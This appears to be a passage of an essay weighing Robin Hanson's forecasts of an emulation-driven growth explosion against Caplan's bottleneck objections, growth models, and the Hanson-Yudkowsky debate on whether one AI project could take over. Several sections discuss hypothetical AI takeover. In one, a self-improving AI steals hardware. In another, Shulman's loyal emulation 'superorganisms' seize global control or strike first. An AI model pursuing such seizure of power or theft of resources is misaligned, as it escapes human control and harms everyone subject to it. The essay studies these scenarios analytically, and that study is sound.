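Caplan answers that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Suppose a power station needs a permit that takes six months. At today's pace, the world economy grows by about 2% in that time. An economy that doubles every month would grow 64-fold, and would run short of power long before the permit arrived.

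But kilo-ems could do six months of paperwork in under five hours, so delays from human deliberation might nearly disappear if ems also ran the permit office. Concrete would still need time to harden, and ships would still take days to cross an ocean. Caplan's objection is therefore strongest for construction, mining and transport. One reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers could use less of both metals, but electronics depends on gold.

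Caplan also objects that a claim this extraordinary should start with a probability near zero, and that two flimsy arguments can't raise it much. He can believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century. But if they do arrive, he thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that the world economy starts doubling every month. He predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him, though he cites no survey.

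A probability of one in a million seems too low. A farmer in 1600 would have had good reason to dismiss the idea of an economy that doubles every 15 years, and growth sped up 67-fold and 250-fold in the two known jumps. Repeating the smaller jump would cut the doubling time to about 12 weeks. This is a reason to take another jump seriously, but it gives much less support to any particular speed.

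In a tweet quoted in *Could AI Accelerate Economic Growth*, Caplan admitted that technology had moved ten times faster over the previous year than he had expected. He still doubted that any one new technology would raise growth by even one percentage point a year.

### When growth theory predicts an explosion

Trammell and Korinek have since studied this mechanism more generally, and find that growth accelerates sharply if machines can substitute well enough for human labour throughout production. In the simplest case, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are the output per machine and per worker. A is then the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, and faster than exponentially if A keeps rising.

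Automating only part of the economy has a much smaller effect. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of software, which is about 2% of the US economy. Even if all software were free, the other 98% would limit growth in total output. Hanson accepts this reasoning. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that no improvement to a single small sector could start a new era, but that replacing human labour could, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

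Automating research alone might not be enough either. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it could raise long-run growth only moderately if good ideas keep getting harder to find or experiments have to happen one after another.

Limited natural resources could also stop an explosion, depending on how easily the economy can do without more of them. They earn less than 5% of income today. If that share stays at 5% while the supply of land and minerals stays fixed, output per machine would fall only by half after 20 doublings of machines and ems, which would matter little in Hanson's short era. But if each machine needs a fixed amount of some scarce material, growth stops when the material runs out.

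*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, adds adjustment costs, which penalise rapid expansion of computing and other capital. These formalise Caplan's point that bottlenecks get worse with speed. In the model, investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. Users can also add a resource that investment can't increase, and vary how much the tasks left to humans hold back the rest.

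Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. They think the odds that widespread automation will cause it this century are roughly even, far above Caplan's near-zero probability. But growth of 30% a year doubles the economy only about every two and a half years, which is much slower than the monthly doubling in Hanson's em economy.

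In one of their models, the economy grows 30% a year when the hardware for an AI worker costs $15,000 and society invests about a fifth of its output, with no further progress in technology. Growth is proportional to the share invested, so even an economy that invested everything would grow only about five times as fast, doubling roughly every six months. To double every month, it would also need hardware that cost about a twelfth as much. Computers could become that cheap, but the model leaves out most of the physical delays that worry Caplan.

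AI has had little effect on total output so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the stock market boom is included. These gains come from spending, and he calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because today's AI has not replaced labour across the economy and a new growth mode could begin almost unnoticed. The growth-modes paper gives an example in which the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks. The first noticeable change is a 6% rise in the growth rate, such as from 4% to 4.24% a year. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

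## Why no single mind takes over

Hanson expects many competing firms and cities to share the em economy, even though an economy that doubles every month gives an enormous advantage to whoever starts first. He also thinks one AI project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

### A small team and a secret discovery

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the passage in which Hanson sets out the scenario he rejects. It has four steps:

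1. A small team has an AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, meaning the overall design of its software, and keeps it secret.
3. The improved AI helps the team find related innovations, which improve it further.
4. Within days to months, the AI becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing, and takes over.

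If the team starts with a millionth of the world's resources, it has to double them about 20 times to match everyone else. To do that in two months, it must double them every three days, ten times as fast as Hanson's em economy grows.

Hanson says this looks like "a super-villain comic book plot". He gives fifteen counterarguments, most only a clause long. The table groups them by the claim they oppose.

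| Claim | Hanson's counterarguments |
|---|---|
| One architectural discovery could transform AI | Architecture has made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research. New architectures are increasingly rare. Better algorithms seem to follow from better hardware. Brains resemble cities and ecosystems, where a mass of good detail matters more than the overall design. |
| Human intelligence is evidence that such discoveries exist | Human and other primate brains differ only modestly. At first the difference only let humans innovate faster. Humans won mainly by sharing culture. They are bad at mental tasks their ancestors didn't need. Many of their biases are useful. Very smart AI would have biases too. Many brain modules contribute to each task, which explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. |
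| A small team could make the discovery | Most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Most economic progress does not come from basic research. |
| Greater intelligence would speed up research enormously | Research is not vastly underfunded. Intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. |

Only three of the fifteen have their own citations. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Romeo Stevens complained that the studies Hanson cites often support much weaker claims than he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed.

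The arguments about architecture have aged worst. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a design that most leading language models now use. But they published it, and their rivals adopted it. None of the fifteen counterarguments deals with secrecy, although the scenario depends on it, as Hanson had argued eight years earlier.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their blog posts appeared in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It plans to build tools that help it build better tools, and to keep the best ones to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries.

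Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

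This is Hanson's best argument against a small team taking over, because it holds even if the team makes a great discovery. But Engelbart's tools left the minds of his team as they were. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. An AI that rewrites its own software might make the thousands of small improvements itself.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a leader can pull ahead. A lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors depend on each other for supplies or can learn what the leader is doing. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it, so they mainly disagreed about which conditions would apply to AI. Hanson pointed out that humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees, who couldn't copy human inventions. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller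 leads because their neighbours could copy what they did.

### Copies and speed are for sale

A project with the first ems could copy its best researcher a thousand times and run each copy at a thousand times human speed, but rivals with ems of their own could do the same. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a billion dollars buys every project about the same amount of thinking. The leader also couldn't easily redesign its ems to be much smarter, if Hanson is right that there are only a limited number of mind tweaks available.

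Rivals can buy this labour only once they have ems too, so Hanson's argument depends on how far ahead the first project is. In the debate, he expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Since he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

A year is a long time for kilo-ems, but the leader wouldn't get twelve monthly doublings out of a one-year lead. Hanson expected the first emulation to be very expensive, so the leader would spend much of its lead making ems cheaper. It would then start selling them, despite the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be so large. Getting regulatory approval and reorganising workplaces could take further months or years. The leader would also need chips, power and factories from other companies, which would profit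 from its growth. Still, even a three-month lead in cheap ems could make it eight times as large as an otherwise equal rival.

Hanson accepts that the gains could be very unequal. The first cities to host ems would have an advantage, especially since fast ems need to live close together. If the last missing technology arrives as an unexpected breakthrough, fewer groups will be ready to use it, so the transition will be narrower. He said in the debate that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. He expected self-interest to restrain the winners, as it has restrained rich and powerful people before.

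### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky later set out his side of the argument more systematically. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three cases:

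- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain needs exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon stalls.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up economic growth, but the whole world contributes to its progress and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** The first AI to get large returns rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

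He supports the third case with human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved greatly without exponentially more natural selection at each stage. Humans then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do both, so he expects it to improve much faster.

Hanson attributes human success to our ancestors crossing a threshold and beginning to share culture, which didn't require a very different brain. This weakens the evidence for a hidden master design. But it also means a modest change in a mind can have enormous consequences, which is part of what worries Yudkowsky. Hanson would need to show that AI has no similar threshold ahead of it.

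A high k would also not be enough for one project to take over, because a worldwide population of AIs could improve explosively together. A project's lead depends on how fast it improves compared with how fast its discoveries leak. Suppose rivals learn each discovery after eight weeks. If the leader doubles its abilities every year, it stays only about 11% ahead. If it doubles them every week, it stays 256 times as capable as its rivals. Hanson's historical cases come from slow-moving industries, where an eight-week lead hardly matters. Yudkowsky describes a mechanism that could make such a lead decisive, but he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

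### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, argued that a single power could use ems to take over, even without a superhuman AI. The first project to develop ems could scan a few experts who share an ideology and make millions of copies with the same aims. A government could do this in secret, test each copy's loyalty exhaustively, and put copies in charge of its weapons and police.

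Hanson replied that twins fight and ideological movements split. He added that profit-seeking projects would choose sane and productive people, who were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". Shulman doubted that profit would determine the choice, arguing that a president who understood what ems could do would nationalise the company.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) develops the argument further. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A superorganism could save an em at its most productive moment and use copies of it as spurs. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Each copy would return to the same saved state after a short period of work, so its values would have no time to drift.

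Shulman thinks these advantages could let superorganisms outbid other ems for hardware. If economies double within weeks, a nation that allows superorganisms could soon become far stronger than the others. It might also accept greater losses in war, such as a first strike that destroys the enemy but kills 90% of the attacker's own population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members with new copies.

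Global control could also come about by agreement rather than force. Two rival superorganisms could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory and regularly reset the inspectors so that the inspectors couldn't carry secrets home. With enough agreements of this kind, the rivals could form a "singleton", a scheme of global governance strong enough to control competition among ems. Shulman thinks this could lead to permanent totalitarianism but could also prevent reckless competition. He applied the same reasoning to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

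Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that shared values are common within a brain, a team or a firm, but much weaker in a nation or the world. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps resetting its copies will innovate less. Ems could also get most of the same benefits through property, contracts and trade. For instance, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay its costs. Hanson concluded that em organisations might grow somewhat larger than today's, but not large enough to include a whole civilisation.

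Losing innovation seriously harms a company that designs new products. It matters much less for soldiers, guards and inspectors, whose employer may value loyalty above originality. Hanson's forecast also relies on huge numbers of short-lived spurs, so he can't dismiss frequent resetting as impractical. Shulman's argument is therefore more convincing for a state that wants control than for a firm competing on price. The state would still have to get ems well before its rivals or reach an agreement with them.

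### Emulation has fallen far behind AI

All of this assumes that ems arrive before ordinary AI reaches human level. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that Hanson held the two technologies to different standards. Surveys of AI researchers generally gave less than 50 years until human-level AI. Hanson instead relied on informal conversations with experts, who told him that their fields had come 5–10% of the way in 20 years. At that pace, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. He thought "roughly a century or so" was plausible for emulation and, as far as Alexander could tell, hadn't asked any neuroscientists.

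Alexander also objected to the "comic book plot" remark. Without the words "genius" and "villain", the scenario is only that some group builds an AI that can edit its own code, and its intelligence then grows very fast. He found this no stranger than a civilisation passing from humans to ems within a year or two.

Alexander's other argument was that engineers rarely copy biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. Hanson expects ems because he thinks copying a brain requires less understanding than designing a mind. But Alexander pointed out that even exact copying is hard, since researchers had not yet made a convincing emulation of a tiny worm. Hanson replied that he claimed more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems arrived than on how likely that was.

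Alexander has been right about the order so far, with AI advancing far ahead of emulation. AI agents now carry out machine-learning research, while nobody has faithfully emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

Brain emulation has made progress too. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). But no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each signal. Without such recordings, researchers can't set a model's parameters reliably. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

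In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest complete brain map so far, of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon posted videos of the "fly" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that most of these demonstrations did not really use the fly's brain to turn what it senses into movement. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, so it isn't enough to reproduce the fly.

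In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. The simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, but says it could take another 20 to 50 years. He expects the first one to combine data from many brains. It would not have any one person's memories or skills, so it would not be an em in Hanson's sense and couldn't replace an experienced lawyer or programmer.

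Early ems would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that one emulation at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Even if each chip rented for only a dollar an hour, an em using 20,000 chips would cost $20,000 an hour. A kilo-em would need 20 million chips, half the stock the same memo projects for the end of 2026. No project could afford many copies at first, which would favour the gradual arrival Hanson expects. If emulation arrives decades from now, when chips are cheap and plentiful, the first project could make many copies at once.

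Hanson's case against a takeover doesn't require ems, however. He has also sought a grant for a three-year study of a world in which no single power dominates and AI comes from a relatively steady accumulation of software tools, rather than from emulations or a dramatic breakthrough in architecture. J. Storrs Hall, an AI writer who commented on Muehlhauser's post in 2016, likewise thought Hanson was probably right about the intelligence explosion but had a weak case for expecting ems first. Hall predicted that once AI began to work, it would attract money and talent that would speed up its development.

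### The race between AI laboratories

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the most capable AI models, and they have repeatedly overtaken one another. Hanson would expect this if knowledge leaks and rivals can buy similar hardware. But companies can choose not to release their strongest models, and an explosive lead would probably begin with an unreleased model.

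Faster progress across the whole field wouldn't settle the question either. AI agents that help with research could be the start of the feedback that Yudkowsky describes, but if every laboratory has them, all the laboratories could speed up together. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would have to compare how much AI speeds up research inside each laboratory, which they can't easily measure.

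Companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, which makes Hanson's picture of a tiny team in a secret laboratory less relevant. A project that starts with a millionth of the world's resources needs 20 doublings to match everyone else, but one that starts with 1% needs only seven. A large company or a government could therefore pull ahead with a much weaker explosion than the one Hanson argued against.
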